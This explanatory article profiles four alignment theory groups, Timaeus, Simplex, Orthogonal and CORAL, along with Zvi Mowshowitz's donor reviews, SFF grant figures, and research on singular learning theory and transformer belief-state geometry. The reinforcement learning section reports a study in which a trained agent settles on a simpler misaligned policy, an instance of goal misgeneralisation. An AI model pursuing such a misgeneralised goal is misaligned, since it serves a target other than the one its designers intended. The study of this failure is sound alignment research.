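# Timaeus, Simplex, Orthogonal and CORAL: four alignment theory groups, their leaders and Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews

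## How Mowshowitz reviewed the four groups

Timaeus, Simplex, Orthogonal and CORAL are four small research groups that try to give AI alignment a mathematical basis. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including in situations they cannot check. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden lead Timaeus and co-founded Resolution, a larger alignment nonprofit, in June 2026. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai lead Simplex, which now works inside the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit. Tamsin Leake leads Orthogonal. Vanessa Kosoy leads CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where she works with Alex Appel. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recommended all four to donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*.

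Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. To train a language model, engineers feed the network text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They measure how badly it predicted using its loss. The loss on one token is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Engineers don't write the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can simply read them off its parameters.

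Timaeus and Simplex both do interpretability research, which explains a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Orthogonal and CORAL work on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent, intended as a basis for alignment. Leake's main proposal, QACI, is to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that hold many probability distributions at once and plan for the worst of them.

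### Where the reviews came from

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which anonymous donors support, and leads Balsa Research, a nonprofit that aims to end the Jones Act, an American shipping law. His charity reviews grew out of his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-making process started by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn wanted to be able to say truthfully that other people decided where his donations went, so each round has outside evaluators, called recommenders. Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he described the job as deciding how worthwhile a donation to each applicant would be, given Tallinn's own charitable goals.

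The fund uses these judgements to set grant amounts through its S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good each further dollar would do. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained, an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn and allocates money where each one's curves show the highest value. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Tallinn enters his own curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts. The process is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everyone finds acceptable.

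*The Big Nonprofits Post* is instead for donors outside the fund who have their own goals. Mowshowitz published editions in 2024 and 2025. On 1 December 2026, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time to renew the post, and gave an update on his outlook and top picks instead. The 2025 entries are therefore his most recent full reviews, and they are a year old.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that he had done little investigation for many of his reviews. In both rounds he worked well over the required hours but still could not investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied heavily on heuristics. He told readers to assume that no organisation got the attention it deserved unless he already knew it from elsewhere. In 2024 he did not look far beyond what he already knew about alignment research on machine learning, the category that includes Timaeus and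 Simplex, because his funds at SFF were limited and he thought other donors could judge such research easily enough.

### The scales and the verdicts

Mowshowitz rated each organisation on confidence and funding need. "High" confidence means that he has enough information to be confident that the organisation is at least a good pick for donors who share its goals and picture of the world. At "medium" or "low" he is less sure, and donors should do more of their own research. Even a "low" rating is praise, because he leaves out, without saying so, any organisation he considers a poor use of the next dollar. "Low" funding need means that less than about $250,000 could probably cover it, "medium" means about $250,000 to $2 million, and "high" means that the organisation could probably make good use of more than about $2 million.

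He also warned that the person he lists as leader is sometimes only whoever was in charge of fundraising. He includes the names mainly so that donors can check they have the right organisation in mind.

| Group | Category | Leaders listed | Funding need | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Machine-learning alignment research | Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden | High | High |
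| Simplex | Machine-learning alignment research | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | Medium | High |
| Orthogonal | Mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations | Tamsin Leake | Medium | High |
| CORAL | Mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations | Vanessa Kosoy | Medium | High |

The four groups have the same confidence grade in the table, so a donor would have to read Mowshowitz's written reviews to choose between them. Identical grades are common in the post, where he gave "high" to 11 of the 17 organisations across these two categories. One of the 11 was the Topos Institute, which also does mathematics for alignment, though he predicted in the same entry that its work would probably come to nothing. The grade therefore concerns whether a donation is reasonable, and a group can get a "high" even if it will probably fail.

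Mowshowitz reviewed Timaeus most favorably. He called its advisers excellent, reported strong praise from several researchers, and wrote that there was evidence of its influence on the research agendas of top AI companies. He thought this made the group look like a "slam dunk" for donors who want to fund interpretability directly. His two-sentence review of Simplex rated it below Timaeus, but he wrote that he would be comfortable backing it. He said it had given "reliable indicators", which he did not specify, that it would do good interpretability work.

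Mowshowitz is more guarded about the two agent foundations groups, Orthogonal and CORAL. He has funded Orthogonal in the past, thinks its work might matter if it succeeded, and calls it a long shot worth trying. His unnamed sources are less enthusiastic than they used to be, but he still recommends it, partly because so few groups are attempting anything with a chance of working. He considers CORAL's research worth continuing "even if the progress isn't what one might hope".

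Mowshowitz's assessments changed very little between the two editions. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) rated Timaeus's funding need as medium and listed only Hoogland as its leader. In 2025 he rated the need as high, listed three leaders, and said he had confirmed his earlier assessment. He reported no such check for the other three groups. The main change to Simplex's entry was the word "still". Kosoy's project had appeared in 2024 under another name, ALTER, with an identically worded assessment. Mowshowitz's sources on Orthogonal had already become less enthusiastic by 2024. The group's 2025 entry added that its outlook was the "old school" view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AI will probably go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it and that most approaches to alignment are a waste of effort.

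### How much the verdicts can bear

Mowshowitz admits that he is not very good at evaluating papers directly. He considers Timaeus's work solid, but his entry on the group relies mostly on other people's opinions. The advisers he names are David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who goes by Davidad, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He reports high praise from Hubinger, the independent researcher John Wentworth, and Kosoy. Because Hubinger is also an adviser, his praise is worth less than an outsider's. Kosoy's is worth more than it might seem, since she competes for some of the same donations and works in a different tradition. All of them are well placed to judge the mathematics, but they work in a small field in which most people know each other. The claim about company research agendas would be the best evidence, but Mowshowitz doesn't name a company.

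Mowshowitz offers even less of an assessment of CORAL's research. He wrote that he wished he had time to dive into theoretical questions of this kind but had decided not to, so his "high" confidence cannot be an opinion on whether infra-Bayesianism is correct or useful. He does note that MIRI used to fund Kosoy and Appel's research, and that they had to find their own money after it changed course. In the 2024 edition, he explained that MIRI had concluded alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, turned mainly to campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress, and dissolved its own agent foundations team. MIRI was not rejecting Kosoy's mathematics, but it did judge that the whole approach would probably be too late, and a donor to CORAL has to disagree with that judgement at least in part.

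Mowshowitz disagrees, and he gives his reasons at the start of the category. He expects that the first AI systems with general human-level ability will be built around large language models. He thinks humanity's chances would be better with a different architecture that people could more easily get to do what they want, and agent foundations is one path to such an architecture. Because few people work on these problems and real progress would be extremely valuable, he thinks the attempt is worth funding even if the typical outcome is too little progress to matter. He adds that decision theory and game theory may help people navigate the arrival of advanced AI even if nobody builds a system on them.

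The main argument is about expected value. If a project has probability *p* of success and success is worth *V*, a gift makes sense when the amount it adds to *p*, multiplied by *V*, exceeds the good the same money would do elsewhere. When humanity's survival is at stake, *V* is so large that a tiny increase in *p* is enough. But the same argument works equally well for any project whose supporters can name a large enough *V*. To choose between projects, a donor needs some idea of *p*, and someone has to study the theory to estimate it. For Orthogonal, Mowshowitz's only new information about *p* is that his sources have become less enthusiastic, which suggests that *p* is lower. For CORAL, he has his expectation that progress may disappoint.

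Mowshowitz himself raises another objection, the danger of "doing decision theory into the void". A theorem may be correct and still change nothing because no one reads the paper or acts on it. He calls this a real issue, made worse by the urgency of other things donors could fund, but he supports the work anyway. The interpretability groups face less of this risk because they study networks that already exist, and he grants that people in this field can at least be confident they are dealing with something real. He worries that interpretability draws too much attention, to the point where people persuade themselves they need nothing else.

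### What the fund paid

Grants are a useful check on the reviews because recommenders have to divide limited money among applicants. SFF's published lists show that each of the four groups received a grant at some point, though the amounts were very unequal.

In the second half of 2023, Orthogonal received $438,000 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with Tallinn as its largest funder, and $275,000 as a speculation grant, a type of award SFF makes before a round is complete. SFF recommended nothing for Orthogonal in the round itself. This may not have been a rejection, because SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed had set its own, to avoid overfunding anyone. Timaeus received $426,000 in the same round and another $29,400 through Lightspeed.

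The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommendations of $343,000 for Timaeus and $74,000 for Simplex. The twelve recommenders were split into three tracks. Mowshowitz was one of three in the Freedom Track, which recommended nothing for either group. This fits his account of giving direct research support low priority. The same track did back mathematical work, with $213,000 for Topos and $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's agent foundations research. Neither Orthogonal nor Kosoy's project appears in the announcement.

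The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus and $140,000 for CORAL, together about 1.2% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round. Of Timaeus's share, $206,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays out only as other donors give. Simplex and Orthogonal are not on the list, but this does not prove that the recommenders turned them down, because the list covers most, but not all, of the recommendations, and some of the groups that Mowshowitz reviews did not apply to the fund.

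The Freedom Track, again with Mowshowitz as one of three recommenders, accounted for $195,000 of Timaeus's total and $71,000 of CORAL's. It recommended $689,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, which has the same "high" grade in his post and which he says he ranked very highly at SFF. The sums therefore differ almost tenfold between groups with the same grade, but readers can't infer one recommender's opinion from a track's total, and the sums also depend on how much money each group could use.

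Timaeus is also the only one of the four groups whose main evidence of donor interest is money from outside the fund. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to it totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses. That is more than the about $1.07 million that SFF and Lightspeed together recommended over the three rounds.

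## Timaeus: Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Timaeus, the group Mowshowitz reviewed most favourably, began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025, it reported having eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. Jesse Hoogland, who trained in physics, was its executive director. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to become head of research. Stan van Wingerden worked on the experiments and the computing infrastructure.

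The group applies singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. Timaeus hopes to use the theory to work out how patterns in training data become algorithms inside a network, and eventually to control that process.

### The shape of the low ground

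Every possible setting of a network's parameters can be pictured as a point on a landscape, with the loss as its height. Training moves downhill. Flat valleys run through the low ground because some changes to the parameters don't affect the loss. For example, if a signal passes through two parameters in a row and only their product matters, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Some parts of a network may also do nothing on the training data. Where valleys cross, the ground is flatter still. Classical statistics doesn't fit this landscape, because it assumes that the ground around a good solution is a simple bowl, where a small step in any direction raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance.

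The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room there is to vary the parameters around a solution without raising the loss much. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a single solution in a trained network. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

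With one parameter *w* and a loss of *w*², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 wide for *w*² and 0.2 wide for *w*⁴. In an ordinary bowl, every parameter contributes 1/2, so λ is half the number of parameters. A parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Only the sum of the two parameters matters, so the low-loss region is a long strip and λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-parameter bowl.

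In SLT, λ is a measure of complexity because a solution with a low λ takes less information to specify. Halving an already small error requires about λ extra bits of precision in the parameters.

### Fit against complexity

Watanabe's results describe an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and never settles on one. With each new data point it shifts weight towards the settings that predicted that point well. After *n* points, it has multiplied the weight of a setting with average loss *L* by *e*^(−*nL*). The total weight of a region also depends on how many good settings the region contains. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the region's minimum have lost nearly all their weight, so the volume that counts is the volume within a tolerance of about 1/*n*, or roughly (1/*n*)^λ. Multiplying these two factors and taking the negative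 logarithm gives the region's free energy:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. A difference of *d* between two regions means odds of *e*^*d* to 1.

Suppose that solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but a λ lower by 5. A's worse fit counts against it by 0.01*n*, and its simplicity counts in its favour by 5 ln *n*. These are equal when *n*/ln *n* = 500, at about *n* = 4,170. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, the odds are more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of A at 3,000 data points, only about 4 to 1 at 4,000, and more than 1,600 to 1 in favour of B at 5,000. The extra data give accuracy more weight relative to simplicity. This is how SLT explains sudden stages in learning, in which the learner stays with a simple solution for a long time and then jumps to a more complex one.

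Real training is different, because gradient descent holds one setting at a time and moves it in small steps. Nobody has proved that it follows the free energy formula. Timaeus uses the Bayesian learner to make predictions, then checks them in real networks.

This requires estimating λ, but no one can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take a noisy walk around them. Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls them back towards the start. The estimate is the average loss along the walk minus the loss at the start, multiplied by *n*/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. With a million data points the multiplier is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 gives a λ of about 72. The estimator was accurate on simplified "linear" networks of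 up to 100 million parameters, whose true λ can be calculated.

### Attention heads and brackets

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the estimator to look for structure inside a small language model. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, cut down to two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers estimated λ for each head separately by varying only that head's parameters, and repeated the measurement throughout training.

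Heads that did similar jobs had similarly shaped λ curves. When a clustering algorithm sorted the heads by their curves alone, its groups matched the types the researchers had identified from behaviour. Heads with a low λ tended to follow simple rules. Induction heads, for example, predict that a sequence seen earlier in the text will repeat. Heads with a high λ had memorised many "multigrams", which are common combinations of three or four tokens, sometimes with other tokens in between.

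The researchers could also measure the loss on different data. Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same λ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. When the team disabled that head, performance suffered most on repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters, which fits a head that has partly specialised in code.

The team's new discovery was what they called the multigram circuit, a set of components that carry out a computation together. Partway through training, the λ measurements suggested that memorising heads in the first layer were losing information about simple multigrams. The team guessed that these heads had begun to supply information to second-layer heads that handled harder patterns. They tested this with a conventional intervention, disrupting the first-layer signal only where it entered one second-layer head, which matches brackets.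 From about the predicted point in training, the disruption made the model worse at closing nested brackets. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true λ of a transformer, and that the method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

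Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently tested the approach on the much larger Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved training checkpoints. They used interventions alone to find a bracket-matching circuit, containing 26 of the model's 144 components, before measuring the geometry. At the end of training, components with a higher estimated λ tended to matter more when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

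They also found that the usual noisy walk moved each parameter in Pythia-1B by several times the parameter's own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the walk was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the estimate contained no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the walk to settings that preserved the model's predictions. Inside that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the first correction beyond it typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. Counting the directions that matter is still useful, but older statistical tools can do that too. Timaeus's claim in early 2025 that scaling its methods to billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about tractability now looks premature.

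### An agent that learns in stages

More recent work extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, a version of the free energy formula holds for an idealised learner. The simplest case that meets these conditions is an environment without randomness in which the agent can play perfectly.

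They then trained real agents with ordinary gradient methods to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically learned in three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. At each change of phase, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ jumped. Across 25 independently trained agents, the mean estimates for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

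Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the full sequence most often. When the agent discounted future reward less steeply, it sometimes skipped the middle phase. The rise in λ is also a fairly weak test of the theory, because almost any reasonable measure of complexity should increase once the mouse starts taking into account where the cheese is. More interestingly, λ drifted down late in the final phase while behaviour stayed the same, which suggests that training was still simplifying the network.

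The middle phase is a small example of an alignment failure called goal misgeneralisation. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have gone to the corner even though its designer wanted it to find cheese. On the SLT view, a simpler, misaligned policy can be the preferred solution for a given amount of data, and it stays preferred as long as its advantage in λ is greater than its extra regret multiplied by *n*/ln *n*. This complicates the common assumption that an agent with imperfect goals just needs more training of the same kind. Elliott and colleagues point out that most theoretical guarantees of safety assume the agent gets close enough to the optimal policy, so a stable misaligned policy of this kind would undermine them.

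### Steering training through data

Companies align their models largely by choosing training data, but they can't predict in much detail how a given choice will shape the network. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared the situation to the early days of steam engines, when engineers needed a science of how the machines worked to prevent disasters. Timaeus divides its programme into "reading", or inferring a network's structure from the geometry of its loss, and "writing", or choosing data so that training produces the desired structure.

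The effect of a training example depends on when a network sees it as well as on its content. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how giving more weight to one training example changes the loss on another. They estimate this influence by taking a noisy walk around the network's current weights and checking whether the losses on the two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one helps with the other.

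SLT predicts that influence will often peak when the learner jumps between solutions. Suppose the learner has weight *p* on one solution and 1 − *p* on another. The jump adds *p*(1 − *p*)*ab* to the covariance between the losses on two examples, where *a* and *b* are the differences between the solutions' losses on each example. This term is largest when *p* = 1/2, halfway through the jump, and for the examples on which the solutions' losses differ most.

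Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network that learned the features of animals and plants. At first, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow", because the network was still learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". They also gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns when training a small language model. Induction heads formed considerably faster when they added the weight just as the heads were starting to appear than when they added it earlier.

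Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use measurements of this kind to steer training. They estimate how a property of the network responds to small changes in the mixture of training data, and use the estimate to choose a better mixture. This is the part of the programme closest to alignment, but researchers can't define honesty as exactly, or check it as easily, as the skill of copying a repeated sequence.

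### Does the theory explain generalisation?

The best-known criticism of SLT concerns generalisation, a network's ability to do well on data it has not seen. A large network could fit its training data with a huge number of functions, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. Some introductions to SLT gave the impression that the theory explains this: low-λ solutions are favoured, low λ means a function is simple, and simple functions generalise.

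In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse rejected the middle step. He described a model that learns polynomials such as *x*⁴ and has several redundant parameters for each of the higher powers. He argued that more parameter settings would then produce complicated polynomials than simple ones, so the model would favour the wrong answers while satisfying all of SLT's assumptions. What a model tends to learn depends on which functions its parameters make easy to express, but SLT's general theorems apply whatever those functions are. Skalse added that the theorems concern the limit of unlimited data, where classical statistics already explains why learning works. He thinks neural networks learn well because far more of their parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

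In the discussion below the post, Murfet was unsure whether the polynomial example worked exactly as described, but he agreed that someone could build a model with this property. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real-world data. He had met people who believed it did, and he called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. He values the theory for helping to understand sudden transitions and the structure that emerges from them, and Skalse thought SLT could be useful there too.

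Murfet did defend one contribution to the harder question. Watanabe's theorems give an expected error on new data of roughly *L*₀ + (λ + ν)/*n*, where *L*₀ is the solution's underlying loss and ν is a second quantity from the theory. Part of the question then becomes why real-world data lead networks to solutions with a low λ. There is some evidence that networks do better when λ is low. Lau and colleagues found that, in an image classifier, training choices that lowered λ also improved accuracy on new images, though this is a correlation in one type of network. Skalse himself expects low λ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, but he argues that the theory doesn't explain why.

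Another critical essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, criticizes the approximation itself. The free energy formula becomes exact as *n* grows without limit, but with a realistic amount of data the error could be enormous in a network with very many parameters. Calculations like the one that gave 4,170 would then be useful only as illustrations. Timaeus mostly uses λ as a measuring instrument. None of these objections rules that out, but they mean that each use needs its own experimental support.

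### The move to Resolution

Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden launched Resolution in June 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and members of the institute's alignment team. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped establish the now standard practice of training models on human feedback. The founders first called the organisation Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because, Resolution explained, a friend had just launched a software verification company with the same name. The new name refers both to a method of logical proof and to "resolution of singularities", a technique in the geometry that SLT relies on.

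The founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and that AI companies' largely experimental methods are unlikely to show in advance that training it will be safe. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it would pursue many theoretical approaches at once and use AI heavily to speed up the research. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley. A handful of research directors will have wide freedom over their areas and report to Irving. The founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they may find evidence that alignment is very hard, and "we might need to yell".

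The founders write that no theory nonprofit has yet managed to affect how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reported that Timaeus has influenced companies' research agendas, but even that would be some way from influencing how they build their models. The founders also say that SLT might find the "knobs" (when to intervene in training) "but not the settings for those knobs" (how the model should behave). They hope the settings can come from Irving's field, scalable oversight, where researchers look for ways to judge the work of AI systems more capable than the judges, for example by having two systems debate. All of the approaches could fail, and the founders are not confident that automated research will work in time.

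Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, about a hundred times what it had recommended for Timaeus. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, so the grant is mainly evidence of one institution's confidence. Resolution has since added an agent foundations team.

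Hoogland and Murfet are founding members of Resolution, but the launch announcement gives neither of them a title. The founders did not say whether Timaeus would close as a legal entity, but the November 2026 version of the paper by Elliott and colleagues still lists Murfet and three co-authors under Timaeus.

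## Simplex: Paul Riechers, Adam Shai and the geometry of belief states

While Timaeus looks for structure in the loss around a trained network, Simplex starts from the training data. Its founders, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, work out what information a perfect predictor of that data would need to track, then look for it inside the network.

Riechers is a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of predicting a chaotic system from its past. Shai spent more than a decade in experimental neuroscience, training rats to perform tasks and recording their brain activity. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he had thought he had good intuitions about how intelligence works until ChatGPT came out and they seemed completely wrong.

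They founded Simplex in 2024. In a funding proposal that year, Simplex wrote that having only two people limited its progress. It had seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in speculation grants through SFF. Simplex seems to have moved to the Astera Institute gradually. The founders began listing Astera as their affiliation on papers in 2025, but in August of that year Astera still called Simplex a grantee. By 2026, Astera's *Team* page listed both men as co-leads of Simplex. Simplex's *Research Scientist* advertisement from the same year is for a job at Astera itself, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion. On its *AI Safety* page, Astera describes Simplex as its largest effort in that field.

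### What the best predictor has to remember

The theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how well a random process can be predicted and what an observer must remember to predict it. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) introduce it with two coins in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%. Someone secretly picks one at random and flips three heads and then a tail. Coin A produces that sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and coin B with probability 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.0384. The coins were equally likely at the start, so an observer's belief in A rises from 50% to 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0384), or about 73%. The best forecast for the next flip weights each coin's probability of heads by the belief in that coin, which gives about a 69% chance of heads. The observer can forget the individual flips, because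 the belief contains everything about them that helps predict later ones.

In most data, the hidden state also changes as the sequence goes on. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unseen states by fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer's belief state is a probability distribution over those hidden states, given the symbols so far. When a new symbol *x* arrives, the observer replaces the old belief *b* with a new one, *b*′:

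*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) / *P*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The sum covers every way of arriving in *j*. Dividing by *P*(*x*), the probability the observer had assigned to *x*, makes the new beliefs add up to one.

One example is a process that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle is gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If a 1 appears, it could be the fixed 1 or the random bit, which is 1 only half the time. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random bit, and from then on the observer knows the state exactly.

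If two histories lead to the same belief, the correct predictions about everything that follows are the same, so a predictor can treat the histories alike. A perfect predictor has to distinguish histories that lead to different beliefs, even when the correct prediction for the next symbol is the same, because the correct predictions for later symbols may differ.

### The triangle and the fractal

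A belief about three possible states consists of three probabilities that add up to one. Any two of them determine the third, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal belief in all three. The general term for this shape, with any number of corners, is a simplex.

The repeating process above can lead an observer to only seven points in the triangle, while Mess3, the process in Simplex's best-known experiment, can lead to infinitely many. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In that experiment, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. An observer who starts at the centre and sees an A moves to (0.85, 0.075,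 0.075). Seeing a B next moves the observer to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the B had come before the A, the first two numbers would be swapped.

Each symbol shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller one, closer to that symbol's corner. After one symbol the belief must lie in one of three smaller triangles, after two symbols in one of nine even smaller ones, and so on. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

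Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a small transformer. They trained it to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences, without giving it any information about hidden states. They then recorded its residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers representing internal activity that each layer reads and adds to. They calculated the correct belief *b* for each sequence and used linear regression to fit *b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*, where *a* is the network's activity after that sequence and *W* and *c* are the fitted coefficients. The regression identified a plane within the 64 dimensions, and the activity in that plane formed the predicted fractal.

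Regression on many numbers can find patterns by chance, so the team ran several checks. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked on the other 80%. The fractal appeared gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fit put every point at the centre of the triangle.

They also trained a transformer on a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal representations (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all layers.

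Computational mechanics specifies what information a perfect predictor needs, but a network could store it in many ways. One hand-built transformer solves this second task perfectly without storing the beliefs in a form that a linear map can read. Trained networks do store them in that form, but researchers had to discover this by experiment.

### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas attention gathers information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. In Mess3, what an attention head collects from an earlier symbol depends only on which symbol it was and how far back it appeared. The team derived a version of the belief update that meets this constraint.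 It starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if the observer had seen only that symbol.

This restricted update produces a different fractal, which the team found in the network's activity immediately after attention. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, stretches and compresses that fractal into something close to the full belief geometry.

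The theory also predicts how quickly attention should fade with distance. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the influence of a symbol *n* steps back is proportional to (1 − 3*x*)^*n*. With *x* = 0.15, it falls by 45% at each step. When *x* is above 1/3, the number in brackets is negative, so the influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head transformers predicted worse in these cases and learned an incomplete geometry. Adding a second head fixed the problem, with one head supplying the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

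This is better evidence for the theory than the fractal alone, because the theory predicted a specific failure and its remedy. The restricted formula is only an approximation, which matched closely when the symbols were fairly noisy clues to the state and less well otherwise. The team has no full mathematical account of the final stretching.

In its July 2025 progress report, Simplex also described sequences that a single quantum bit could generate but that would require a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states. Transformers trained on these sequences learned the compact quantum geometry, though they were ordinary networks running on ordinary computers and only the mathematics of their representations was quantum. The result removes the wider theory's assumption that beliefs must always form a simplex.

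### Two sources at once

Language models learn from many kinds of text, including forum posts, manuals and computer code. To predict well, they have to infer both the kind of text and its current state. Ray and colleagues built a small example of this problem by drawing each training sequence from one of two versions of Mess3, picked at random. Both versions used the same three symbols. The combined process has six hidden states, so a belief about which state it is in has five dimensions, while the probabilities of the next symbol have only two.

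A linear map recovered the five-dimensional belief on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure gave about 0.45 on an untrained network, so a fit can extract a good deal even from random weights. The geometry also matched the prediction. Each source has its own triangular fractal, scaled by how strongly the observer believes in that source. As evidence for one source builds up, its triangle grows and the other shrinks towards a point.

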